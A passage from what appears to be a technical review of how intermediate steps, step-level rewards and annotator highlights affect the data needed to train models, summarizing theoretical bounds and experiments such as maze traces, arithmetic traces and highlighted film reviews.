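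Their bound for full chains multiplies d by a second dimension that can be exponentially larger. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also removed the dependence on length, for learners that predict each example before seeing its chain, but its measure of richness can be infinite for simple classes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) then proved a bound that no method can improve in general. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as for learning to predict a single token, and it holds even if the learner must reproduce every step correctly.

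Li's method is far too slow to use, because it has to consider every chain the class could generate and start again for each new question. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for a vocabulary of two tokens with a simple vote. Its method trains several rules on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority. With 1,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure, 16 rules are enough. The vote works because different rules tend to go wrong at different steps. A single rule that fits all the training chains, which is closer to the ordinary practice of training one network, can still need log T times as many examples.

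| Source | Training data | Order of examples needed, for two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | Final answers | dT/ε at most |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2025 | Full chains | d log T/ε |
| Hanneke and colleagues, April 2026 | Final answers | Almost any growth from constant to linear in T |
| Hanneke and colleagues, April 2026 | Full chains | No dependence on T, but more than d/ε |
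| Li, July 2026 | Full chains | d/ε |
| Altabaa and colleagues, November 2026 | Full chains | d/ε, by majority vote |

Full chains can also save computing time, which may matter more than the saving in examples. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of the last d tokens passes a threshold. About d² examples are enough with either full chains or final answers alone, however long the chain. Linear programming can quickly find a suitable rule from full chains, but if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no algorithm can do so from final answers alone in a reasonable (polynomial) time.

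### Chain-of-thought information

The bounds so far all contain 1/ε, as if a full chain were no better than an answer at exposing a rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of questions. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, replaced ε with a measure of how well the chains expose such a rule. For two rules h₁ and h₂, which each give a chain and an answer to every question x, they define

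I(h₁, h₂) = −ln P[h₁ and h₂ give the same chain and the same answer to x].

I(h*, h) is 0 if the true rule h* and another rule h always agree, and it grows as they agree less often. The chain-of-thought information at error level ε is the smallest value of I(h*, h) over all rules h whose answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of questions. It is therefore the value for the bad rule that is hardest to detect.

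A bad rule matches all of n training chains with probability at most e^(−n·I(ε)). The argument for known slacks in the previous section now applies with I(ε) in place of ε, and for M candidate rules it gives

n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

Suppose there are a million candidate rules and the target error is 1%. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so learning from final answers alone requires 13.8/0.01, or about 1,400 examples. If the chain-of-thought information is 0.5, learning from full chains requires 13.8/0.5, or about 28. Adding the term for δ, with a 5% chance of failure, raises these figures to about 1,680 and 34, and the ratio is still 50. A value of 0.5 means that even the bad rule that is hardest to detect produces a different chain or answer on 39% of questions, although its answer may be wrong on only slightly more than 1%.

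The information I(ε) is never less than ε, so under these assumptions the steps can't do harm. They give no advantage if they are unrelated to how the answer arises. If every chain spells out the whole rule, the information is infinite and one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, some bad rule fits all the data with probability at least δ.

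Simulations tested the prediction on finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer is whether the machine ends in an accepting state, and the chain is the list of states it passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that full chains would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. With 500 trials at each sample size, the measured factor was between 100 and 1,000. The predicted advantage grew with string length because longer strings use more of the machine's transitions. Showing only the first part of the list of states kept most of the benefit.

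The second test used weighted sums over the last eight tokens, with chains of 16 steps. The theory predicted a factor of 6, and the simulation gave about 5. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that each step in an automaton's chain shows an entry in the machine's table, namely the state that follows a symbol, while each step of the threshold rule shows only whether the weighted sum was large enough.

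The size of the saving also depends on the unit of data. Each automaton chain contains ten states, so a 600-fold saving in examples is about a 60-fold saving in labels. Each threshold chain contains 16 tokens, so a fivefold saving in examples still requires about three times as many tokens. That is worthwhile if a program records the steps automatically, but not if a person must write each one. The simulated learner also chose at random among all the rules that fitted the data, which is possible for small classes of rules but isn't how anyone trains a neural network.

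### Steps that do not come from the rule

These guarantees require that a single rule in the class generated every step from the text before it. An explanation written afterwards may not meet this condition. Suppose a teacher already knows that the solution to an equation is 14 and begins the explanation with "try 14." The step is correct, but nothing before it shows how to get the number, so the learner can't use it to find the first step for a new equation. Written rationales for preferences and training answers that state ethical reasons may have the same problem. For example, an annotator may prefer one response at a glance and compose a reason later.

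When the condition fails, training on the steps can make learning worse. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule in the class fits all the answers but no rule fits any of the chains. All the rules then tie, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on whole chains has no basis for choosing. A learner that used only the answers would still have the usual guarantee.

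Learning from correct steps can still be hard if they come from several sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) mentions MathInstruct, a training set that combines 13 collections of worked solutions, some in ordinary language and some as computer programs. The paper considers two rules that always give the same answer but reach it differently. It proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, mixing chains of steps from both can make learning computationally hard, even if the learner knows which source wrote each chain. The obstacle is computing time, not the number of examples. It disappears if the learner can choose which source to ask about which question, or if it has a small set of chains from one source alone.

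### Questions with several right answers

The theory also assumes that each question has one right answer, so it doesn't cover proofs, programs or most requests to a chatbot. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. They compared showing the learner a correct answer with telling it whether its own answers are correct, and found that the first can be much less useful than the second.

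In the simplest example, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under most of the candidate rules, 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. Under the one remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. After a single verdict on the answer 1, the learner can always answer 1 if it was correct, or always answer 2 if it was not. But if the demonstrator never gives the answer 1, the learner cannot tell these cases apart, and no number of demonstrations guarantees a low error.

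Other classes can be learned from demonstrations but may require many of them. If each question has up to ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the target error, while the number of verdicts needed grows only as 1/ε. With two correct answers and a target error of 5%, 1/ε^ℓ is 400 and 1/ε is 20. A verdict is a form of outcome supervision, so in these cases the less detailed signal needs fewer examples. The training method also matters. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual method, which makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail when several answers are correct, and gives another method that does nearly as well as the demonstrator.

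### Training on the wrong steps

If steps help because they reveal the rule, steps from an unrelated problem should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path from start to goal. Some models were given only the path. Others were first given a trace of the cells examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. As a placebo control for the content of the steps, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes for a third group, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze.

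The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved. The training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also produce mazes without loops, while the "drunkard's walk" produces open caves.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
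| Swapped trace and path | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The traces made a very large difference, but it didn't matter whether they belonged to the right maze. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, those given traces swapped from other mazes reached 89% accuracy on the same kind of maze, compared with 56% for those given correct traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share increased. They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

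School mathematics gave a different result. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 2026) trained small models on computer-generated word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. A program can check every step of these solutions. Besides swapping traces, the researchers scrambled the words in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. The table again gives percentages of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

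| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces. The 82% looks good only because most test problems were short. Correct traces helped a lot, especially on problems longer than any in training, so here the content of the steps affected how the models handled unfamiliar questions. Light scrambling did no harm, perhaps because the later steps still showed how to combine the quantities.

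The maze result is consistent with the theorems, which limit how many examples a learner needs when the theorems' assumptions hold. No rule can predict the search through one maze from the layout of another, so the theorems' guarantees don't cover swapped traces. The result shows that steps can help for reasons outside the theory. A trace from another maze still contains examples of how cells and moves fit together, and writing one gives the network more computation before it outputs a path. Someone who compared full solutions with bare answers, without a placebo, would attribute all of this benefit to the information in the steps.

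Neither experiment shows by what factor intermediate steps reduce the data needed, because neither measures how accuracy changes with the number of examples for each kind of training. In the mathematics experiment, the generator supplied fresh problems throughout training, so the model trained without traces had ample data. Its 25% accuracy on problems with 15 operations suggests that it had trouble finding the rule, or applying it without writing out the steps, so more examples with only final answers might not have helped.

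## Theory: scoring each part or only the whole

A model can learn by copying the steps of a worked solution, or it can write its own answer and have it scored, either part by part or as a whole. Theorists have studied how many more examples are needed when only the whole is scored, both for collections of parts and for sequences of decisions.

### One bad sentence spoils the document

Suppose a document counts as bad if it contains at least one bad sentence. Annotators label only whole documents, and the learner looks for a rule about sentences that reproduces those labels. Learning theorists call this multiple-instance learning. They first studied it for drug design, where a molecule can take several shapes and binds to its target if at least one shape fits. The experiment shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape fit.

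Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, worked out how the difficulty grows with the number of parts. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of sentence rules, and r the largest number of sentences in a document. They proved that the resulting class of document rules has a VC dimension of at most

max{16, 2d log₂(2er)}, where e is about 2.718.

Like the proof for chains of thought, this one counts behaviors. Two sentence rules can disagree about a document only if they disagree about at least one of its sentences. The rules can therefore label m documents of r sentences each in no more ways than they can label the rm sentences, which is at most (erm/d)^d. As a result, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of r. For the class of 50-feature rules, with d = 51, the bound is about 615 for documents of 12 sentences and about 1,270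 for documents of 1,000.

Some growth with r is unavoidable, because Sabato and Tishby constructed classes for which the document rules have a VC dimension of at least d⌊log₂ r⌋. For documents of 1,000 sentences, the worst-case VC dimension is between 9d and 25d. A learner with a label on every sentence can still need about d/ε documents, since all the sentences in a document might be copies of one another. In the worst case, sentence labels reduce the number of 1,000-sentence documents needed by a factor of at most about 25, but each document needs 1,000 labels instead of one.

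The guarantee covers only labeling whole documents. Sabato and Tishby point out that if every document contains both a good and a bad sentence, every label is "bad" and the learner can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Document labels also leave room for shortcuts, such as favoring longer answers. If the training documents with false claims are exactly the ones with rude remarks, a rule that detects rudeness labels every training document correctly but misses false claims in documents without rude remarks.

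### Trajectories and coverage

When a model solves a problem or uses tools, each step it takes affects the situations it faces later. Reinforcement learning theory describes this as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, where H is the number of steps, called the horizon. In mathematics, a state could be the solution so far and an action the next line. Each step earns a reward r(s, a), and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. Process supervision provides the reward for every step, while outcome supervision provides only the sum.

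Training changes the policy, which is how the model chooses its actions, so a reward model fitted to the old policy's trajectories must score trajectories from the new policy. Coverage measures how well the old data represent these new trajectories. The state-action coverage coefficient, C, compares how often the new policy takes an action in a state with how often that state-action pair appears in the old data. It is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second across all pairs. The trajectory coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories.

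The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, the state records only the step number, and the data come from choosing between the actions with equal probability. A new policy that always follows one particular sequence takes each of its actions twice as often as they appear in the data, so C is 2. But the whole sequence appears in only about one in a million trajectories, so the trajectory coefficient is about a million.

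### Turning totals into step rewards

Theorists had generally assumed that outcome supervision needs good trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that state-action coverage is enough for data collected in advance. Their method converts outcome data into process data:

1. Split the trajectories, with their totals, into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, as measured by squared error.
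3. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Train on the second half with any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

With n trajectories, totals between 0 and 1, and M candidate reward functions, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's average total by at most an amount of order

H^(3/2) × √(C ln(M/δ)/n).

Fitted rewards can add up to the right total even when they are wrong at individual steps, for example when one is 0.3 too high and the next is 0.3 too low. The proof shows that such errors do little harm when different trajectories pass through the same states. Suppose openings A and B lead to the same state, and endings X and Y continue from it. If the fitted totals are right for A–X, A–Y and B–X, then X and Y must have the same error, and so must A and B. The total for B–Y is therefore right too, even if B–Y was never in the data. The learner needs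 correct totals for new trajectories, and it can get them without correct rewards for individual steps.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon." Those factors can be large. The number of trajectories that their bound gives for reaching an error of ε is of order H³C ln(M/δ)/ε², and H³ is 1,000 for 10 steps and a million for 100 steps. However, this is an upper bound, not a measured gap. A better proof might shrink it, and standard guarantees for step rewards also contain powers of H.

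The result also extends to preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, including training with DPO. The bound on the required number of preferences then has an extra factor of V²e^(4V), where V is the largest possible total reward. Raising V from 1 to 3 multiplies this factor by about 27,000. When one answer is far better than the other, it wins almost every time, so comparisons give little information about how much better it is. The extra factor comes from using preferences instead of numerical scores, not from the lack of step rewards.

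The theorem guarantees much less for language models. If the state is the entire text so far, two different openings can never lead to the same state, and the last state contains almost the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. The coefficient C can grow exponentially with length, so the guarantees for both kinds of supervision are very weak.

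### Step rewards without annotators

Outcome checks can also produce step rewards directly. A developer can have the model finish a partial solution many times and record how often it succeeds. The success rate after a step is that step's Q-value. The step's advantage is its Q-value minus the success rate before the step. Developers have trained process reward models on both quantities.

Jia and colleagues proved that advantages are safe to use as step rewards. For any old policy that supplies the continuations, a new policy's expected advantages add up to its average outcome minus the old policy's. The old policy's average is constant, so maximizing the sum of advantages also maximizes the average outcome. Q-values lack this property, and the researchers constructed a problem in which the best policy according to Q-values falls short of the best possible outcome by at least a third of the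 reward scale.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. A model can start a problem with algebra or geometry. If it starts with algebra, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. If it starts with geometry, it always succeeds when its next step is careful and always fails when that step is careless. The current model chooses geometry and is always careless.

| Solution | Success rate | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
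|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Geometry, careful | 1.0 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Geometry, careless | 0.0 | 0 + 0 = 0.0 | 0 + 0 = 0.0 |

Q-values favor algebra because they count its 60% chance of success twice. Advantages count only the change at each step, so they rank the three solutions correctly.

This method replaces annotators' time with computing time. It also measures something different from what an annotator would judge, since an incorrect step loses almost no reward if the model nearly always recovers from it.

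### When the total hides the signal

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses which trajectories to try. The paper measures difficulty by coverability, the coverage coefficient of the best data set anyone could collect for the problem. Its algorithm learns only from each trajectory's total reward, and its bound is within a factor of about H, the number of steps, of the bound for a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards. For 100 steps, that factor is about 100 instead of a million.

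Fitting step rewards first can fail in this setting. In one of their examples, the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option 1 or 0.19 for option 2. A wrong reward function assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to option 1 and 0.39 to option 2. Both functions give option 2 a total of 0.39, so a learner that has tried only option 2 may settle on the wrong function, conclude that option 2 is better, and never try option 1. Trying option 1 once would reveal the mistake, because it earns a total of 0.40, not 0.38. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this failure by fitting the rewards and the expected future totals together, favoring optimistic estimates.

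They also found a problem with only two steps in which outcome supervision is exponentially worse. The learner has to find a hidden direction v among many candidate directions in d dimensions. It picks a candidate a, and the two steps then have average rewards of

step 1: [1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − b)]/3

step 2: [1 − a·v]/3.

The product a·v is 1 if the candidate is correct, and smaller the further it points from v. The learner can therefore tell from the second reward, apart from noise, how close it is. In the total, however, the two a·v terms cancel and leave [2 + max(0, a·v − b)]/3. The construction sets b so that every wrong candidate has the same average total, 2/3. With b = 2/3, the correct candidate averages 7/9.

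A learner that receives only totals has to search the candidates more or less one by one, and there can be as many as 1.5^(d/2) of them, or about 640 million for d = 100. With step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough, which is a million for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 if we ignore constants and logarithms. Doubling d to 200 raises the possible number of candidates to about 4 × 10¹⁷, while the number of attempts that are enough with step rewards rises to 4 million.

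This is consistent with the near-equivalence. No data set can cover all the candidates well, so the coverability coefficient is as large as the number of candidates, and the bound for outcome supervision is exponential too. The step-reward learner avoids the exponential data requirement because the second reward depends linearly on v, which can't be seen from the total reward.

Rewards that cancel so neatly are artificial, but all-or-nothing outcomes are more familiar, and they also hide progress. Consider a ten-digit combination lock and data from random attempts. If the lock showed how many digits were correct, the outcome would be a sum of separate step rewards, the state would need to include only the position, and C would be 10. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the state must also include whether all the earlier digits were right, and C is 10 billion. If a light came on after each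 correct digit, 100 attempts would be enough to open the lock. Step labels can therefore have a huge advantage for a model that almost never succeeds, and a much smaller one for a model that already solves a third of its problems.

### Locating a faulty step

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to find out whether a particular step is faulty. In this model, later steps partly wash out the difference that a fault makes. Each one preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical signal, so at most η^(H−t) of the signal from step t reaches the outcome. A test whose two error probabilities add up to at most ε then needs at least

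(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² measures how much the fault changes the state immediately after step t. The formula applies when the remaining signal, η^(H−t)Δ², is at most 1.

With η = 0.9, detecting a fault 100 steps before the end requires about 38,000 times as many outcomes as detecting the same fault at the last step. Emadi calculates that when Δ² is 0.1, a million outcomes can reveal faults up to about 110 steps back, or 32 steps if η is 0.7. Each intermediate check restarts the decay. A check every ten steps would cut the factor of 38,000 to about 3, so a developer might get most of the benefit without labeling every step. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best for the hardest step when all steps lose signal at the same rate.

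This exponential barrier assumes that η is below 1 and that the test uses only outcomes. If later steps preserve every distinction, as some deterministic processes do, the signal doesn't decay. Emadi argues that the signal usually does decay in written reasoning, because solutions with different meanings at one step can arrive at the same meaning at the next. The learner in this setting can also read the intermediate states, which could show much sooner that a step has started to behave differently, though not whether the new behavior is correct.

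The barrier also applies most strongly to faults that hardly affect the outcome. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and 100 steps remaining, a fault changes the success rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. Missing it matters little to a developer who only wants correct final answers, but a developer who wants every step to be sound, for example because people will rely on the reasoning, needs step labels. The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues guarantee a high total reward, not correct judgments of individual steps.

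Emadi's explanation is instead that coverage worsens exponentially with the horizon, which puts the problem outside the conditions Jia and colleagues assume. This is plausible for raw text but need not hold for the abstract states in Emadi's own model. If every state can follow every other with a probability of at least 5%, each state makes up at least 5% of the data at every step after the first. No policy can then visit a state more than 20 times as often as it appears in the data, however long the horizon. The mixing that makes faults hard to locate can therefore also improve coverage.

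Even perfect step labels can mislead if training adds them up. Emadi notes that a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, averages 99 correct steps but gets all of them right only 37% of the time. Suppose one model makes exactly one error in every 100-step proof, while another writes perfect proofs 90% of the time and gets half the steps wrong in the rest. Adding up the labels favors the first model, which averages 99 correct steps to the second's 95, even though only the second ever produces a valid proof.

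### The n/ln n ratio

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a more exact figure for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution reaches the right answer. According to Guo, outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many solutions as step labels, where n is the number of steps. That ratio is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim assumes "chain non-redundancy," meaning that the models under consideration can produce the same answers by different steps.

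The bounds in the thesis don't imply the n/ln n ratio, so it is better treated as a conjecture. According to these bounds, with n steps and T training examples, the verifier's error is at most dn ln(T/n)/T with step labels and at least dn ln(T)/T with outcome labels, where d is a measure of complexity similar to the VC dimension. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the two bounds differ by a factor of only 1.5. The proof in the appendix uses a weaker bound for outcome labels that doesn't establish any advantage for step labels.

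In Guo's separate measurement on MATH, a collection of competition problems, a verifier needed 4.8 times as many solutions with outcome labels as with step labels to reach an error rate of 15%. The solutions averaged 14.3 steps, and the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after correcting for mistakes in the step labels. The measured ratio is close to the prediction, but it doesn't test the figure of 6.7, which is for a different length. A result at one average length also can't distinguish n/ln n from, say, n/3. Step supervision used about a fifth as many solutions as outcome supervision but, at about 14 labels per solution, three times as many labels.

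Guo correctly notes that this ratio would not conflict with the result of Jia and colleagues. Their result is an equivalence up to polynomial factors, which allows a gap of n/ln n, and judging solutions is a different task from learning to write them.

### The disagreement that remains

Different assumptions explain only part of the dispute. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weak algorithms rather than missing information. Emadi argues that when a network trained on outcomes makes nearly the same prediction for every early step, it may be doing the best the data allow. Neither theory establishes which explanation is right for language models. The true size of the polynomial gap is also unknown, because neither Jia and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues prove that, with good coverage, learning from outcomes must require more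 data by a factor of some power of H.

Outcomes can provide nearly as much information as step rewards if a network treats different texts with the same meaning as the same state, because different solutions then often pass through the same states. Otherwise, the argument about openings A and B does not apply. A developer could test whether a network treats such texts as the same state by collecting pairs of solutions that reach the same intermediate result in different words, adding the same next step to both, and checking whether a reward model trained only on outcomes values that step equally in each.

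## Experiments with highlighted words and marked image regions

Most experiments with highlighted words and bounding boxes have used classifiers, which choose from a few fixed labels. A classifier's accuracy is easy to plot against the number of training examples, so these experiments come close to measuring how much data the marks save. One of them also uses random marks as a placebo control.

### A penalty for relying on unmarked input

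Most recent methods are forms of explanation regularization, which adds a term to the usual training loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the objective as

loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss.

The classification loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss penalizes the model for relying on input that the annotator did not mark, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. The marks are a form of privileged information.

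To compute the penalty, a developer needs a number for how much the model relies on each word or pixel, which researchers call an attribution. A common choice is attention, the weights with which a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) combines information from different tokens. The weights add up to 1, so if an annotator highlights two words out of ten, the target is 0.5 for each highlighted word and 0 for the rest. A model that spreads its attention evenly gives every word 0.1, so its average distance from the target is (2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1)/10, or 0.16. Training reduces this distance by shifting attention to the two highlighted words.

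Another choice is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel or word vector changed slightly. The penalty adds up the gradients outside the marked region.

A model can satisfy either penalty without changing how it decides. Suppose an annotator highlights "tedious" in a review that ends with a question mark, and the model has learned that question marks go with negative reviews. A lower layer of the network can copy information about the question mark into the vector for "tedious." If the top layer then attends only to "tedious," a penalty on top-layer attention falls to zero, although the question mark still determines the answer. A gradient penalty can fail because gradients measure only the effect of tiny changes, so a cue can have a gradient near zero even if removing it completely would reverse the decision.

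### Highlights on movie reviews

The idea of collecting highlights to save labels predates these penalties. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a support vector machine to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They made contrast examples by deleting one highlighted phrase from a review at a time. The classifier should be less sure about the shortened review, because part of the evidence is gone. For a review x with label y (+1 or −1) and a contrast example v, they added the constraint

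y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ),

where w contains the weights of the words, μ is the required drop in confidence and ξ is the slack. If μ is 0.2 and a negative review scores −1.0, the version without "yawn" should score −0.8 or higher. In effect, the highlighted words must together count toward the label. This is a soft version of the constraints in the theory of explanations that rule out candidate rules.

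The data were 2,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases in each of 1,800 reviews, and the other 200 served as the test set. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that the classifier labeled correctly.

| Training reviews | None highlighted | Half highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
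| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

A set of 800 highlighted reviews did better than 1,600 plain ones, so highlighting cut the number of reviews needed at that level of performance by a factor of at least 2. The exact factor is unknown because plain reviews never reached 89.3%. Highlighting half the reviews gave nearly all the benefit. The advantage of highlighting grew from 2.4 points with 800 reviews to 3.7 with 1,600.

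The text outside the highlights still mattered. Classifiers trained only on the highlighted phrases did even worse than classifiers trained on reviews with those phrases removed. Annotators' marks are therefore a poor guide to what a model can safely ignore.

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators. Three of them took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long per unit of text to classify and highlight as to classify alone. The fourth, who was the fastest at classifying alone, took 4.5 times as long. At a ratio of 2, classifying and highlighting all 800 reviews takes as long as classifying 1,600, and gives slightly better accuracy. Highlighting only 400 of the 800 takes as long as classifying 1,200, and still gives better accuracy than classifying 1,600. At the fourth annotator's ratio, highlighting 400 of the 800 would take as long as classifying 2,200, so that person's time might be better spent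 on plain labels.

None of the training setups in this experiment used random highlights, so the gain could have come partly from adding constraints, regardless of which words were highlighted.

### The same reviews with pretrained models

The 2007 classifier started with no information about English. It had to estimate weights for 17,744 words and punctuation marks from at most 1,600 reviews, and the highlights indicated which words mattered. A pretrained model already represents "tedious" and "dull" as similar words with a negative tone. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggested that for some tasks people may be unable to give such a model any information that it doesn't already contain or couldn't infer from the input.

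Hase and Bansal distinguished three ways to use an explanation. It can be an extra output, an extra input, or a prior, meaning a preference for some model weights over others. Explanation regularization is a prior. They thought explanations were most promising as inputs, so they built a system that searches a store of past explanations and gives the relevant ones to the classifier along with each new example. On an artificial task they designed so that explanations supplied missing information, this raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95%. On three existing datasets with human explanations, it brought no improvement. They concluded that the real data did not meet at least one of the six conditions they had identified for success.

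Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested explanation regularization on several datasets, including the highlighted film reviews from 2007. They used two pretrained models, BERT and the more capable DeBERTa, and five formulas for the attention penalty. As a placebo control, they moved the highlights in each training text to an equal number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the annotator's choices where possible.

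The table shows BERT's F1 scores, averaged here over the five formulas. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. "Familiar" means new film reviews from the same collection. "Unfamiliar" is an average over four test sets of other texts, such as reviews of local businesses and products.

| Training reviews | Familiar: no penalty | Familiar: human highlights | Familiar: random words | Unfamiliar: no penalty | Unfamiliar: human highlights | Unfamiliar: random words |
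|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 55 | 45 | 53 | 50 |
| 200 | 48 | 66 | 64 | 44 | 57 | 56 |
| 500 | 74 | 89 | 87 | 52 | 72 | 73 |
| 1,472 | 92 | 93 | 91 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

As in the reruns of privileged-information experiments, most of the benefit did not depend on the content of the extra information. BERT scores 89 with 500 highlighted reviews, and needs between 500 and 1,472 plain reviews to match that. But it scores 87 with 500 reviews that have random words marked instead, and on unfamiliar texts the random words do as well as the real highlights. Without this placebo, the results would look like strong evidence for highlights. With all 1,472 reviews, the penalty hardly helps.

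Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the penalty acts as noise that makes it harder for a model to memorize a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that memorizing was the only way to fit the data. Ordinary models began memorizing after 70 to 100 training steps, but the penalized models did not, and it made little difference whether the highlights were human or random. If this explanation is right, a developer could get the same benefit by preventing memorization in other ways, without paying for highlights.

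Human highlights helped more with hate speech. DeBERTa, trained on 500 social media posts, averaged 65 with human highlights, 51 with random words and 39 with no penalty. Scores with random words varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs failed to learn, so the highlights may mainly have made training more reliable. With 14,102 posts, the averages were 73, 72 and 68. Human highlights then had almost no advantage over random words, but training with either penalty still gave higher scores than training without one.

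On the film reviews, pretraining saved many more labels than highlights did. DeBERTa scored 91 after training on 100 reviews without highlights. The 2007 classifier needed 1,600 highlighted reviews to reach 92% accuracy, although the two test sets were not identical. DeBERTa's high score left little room for highlights to help. With 100 highlighted reviews, DeBERTa scored between 87 and 93 with four of the five penalty formulas and failed to learn with the fifth.

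### When models really do follow the highlights

Random words might work as well as human highlights because the penalty seldom changes what the model relies on. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training a pretrained language model on short film-review excerpts with one measure of reliance, then examining it with others. They repeated each setup 15 times.

They scored each measure by how often it ranked a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, with 50% being chance. With a penalty on attention in the top layer, the score for top-layer attention rose from 36% to 79%. The scores for two measures that trace information through the whole network changed far less. One rose from 59.0% to 64.5%, and the other went from 58.5% to 58.4%. In a layer-by-layer check, only the top layer had changed much. The model still used other words through the lower layers, as in the question mark example.

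The researchers then made the model follow the highlights more closely by training it to classify as well as possible while keeping the explanation loss near its minimum. They measured reliance across the whole network, either by following attention through every layer or with gradients. This did change what the model relied on: in the version that followed attention, an independent measure of agreement with the highlights rose from 58% to 81%. The table gives F1 scores for new excerpts from the same source and for four other sets of reviews.

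| Training | Same source | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary penalty, top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict limit, attention through all layers | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Strict limit, gradients | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

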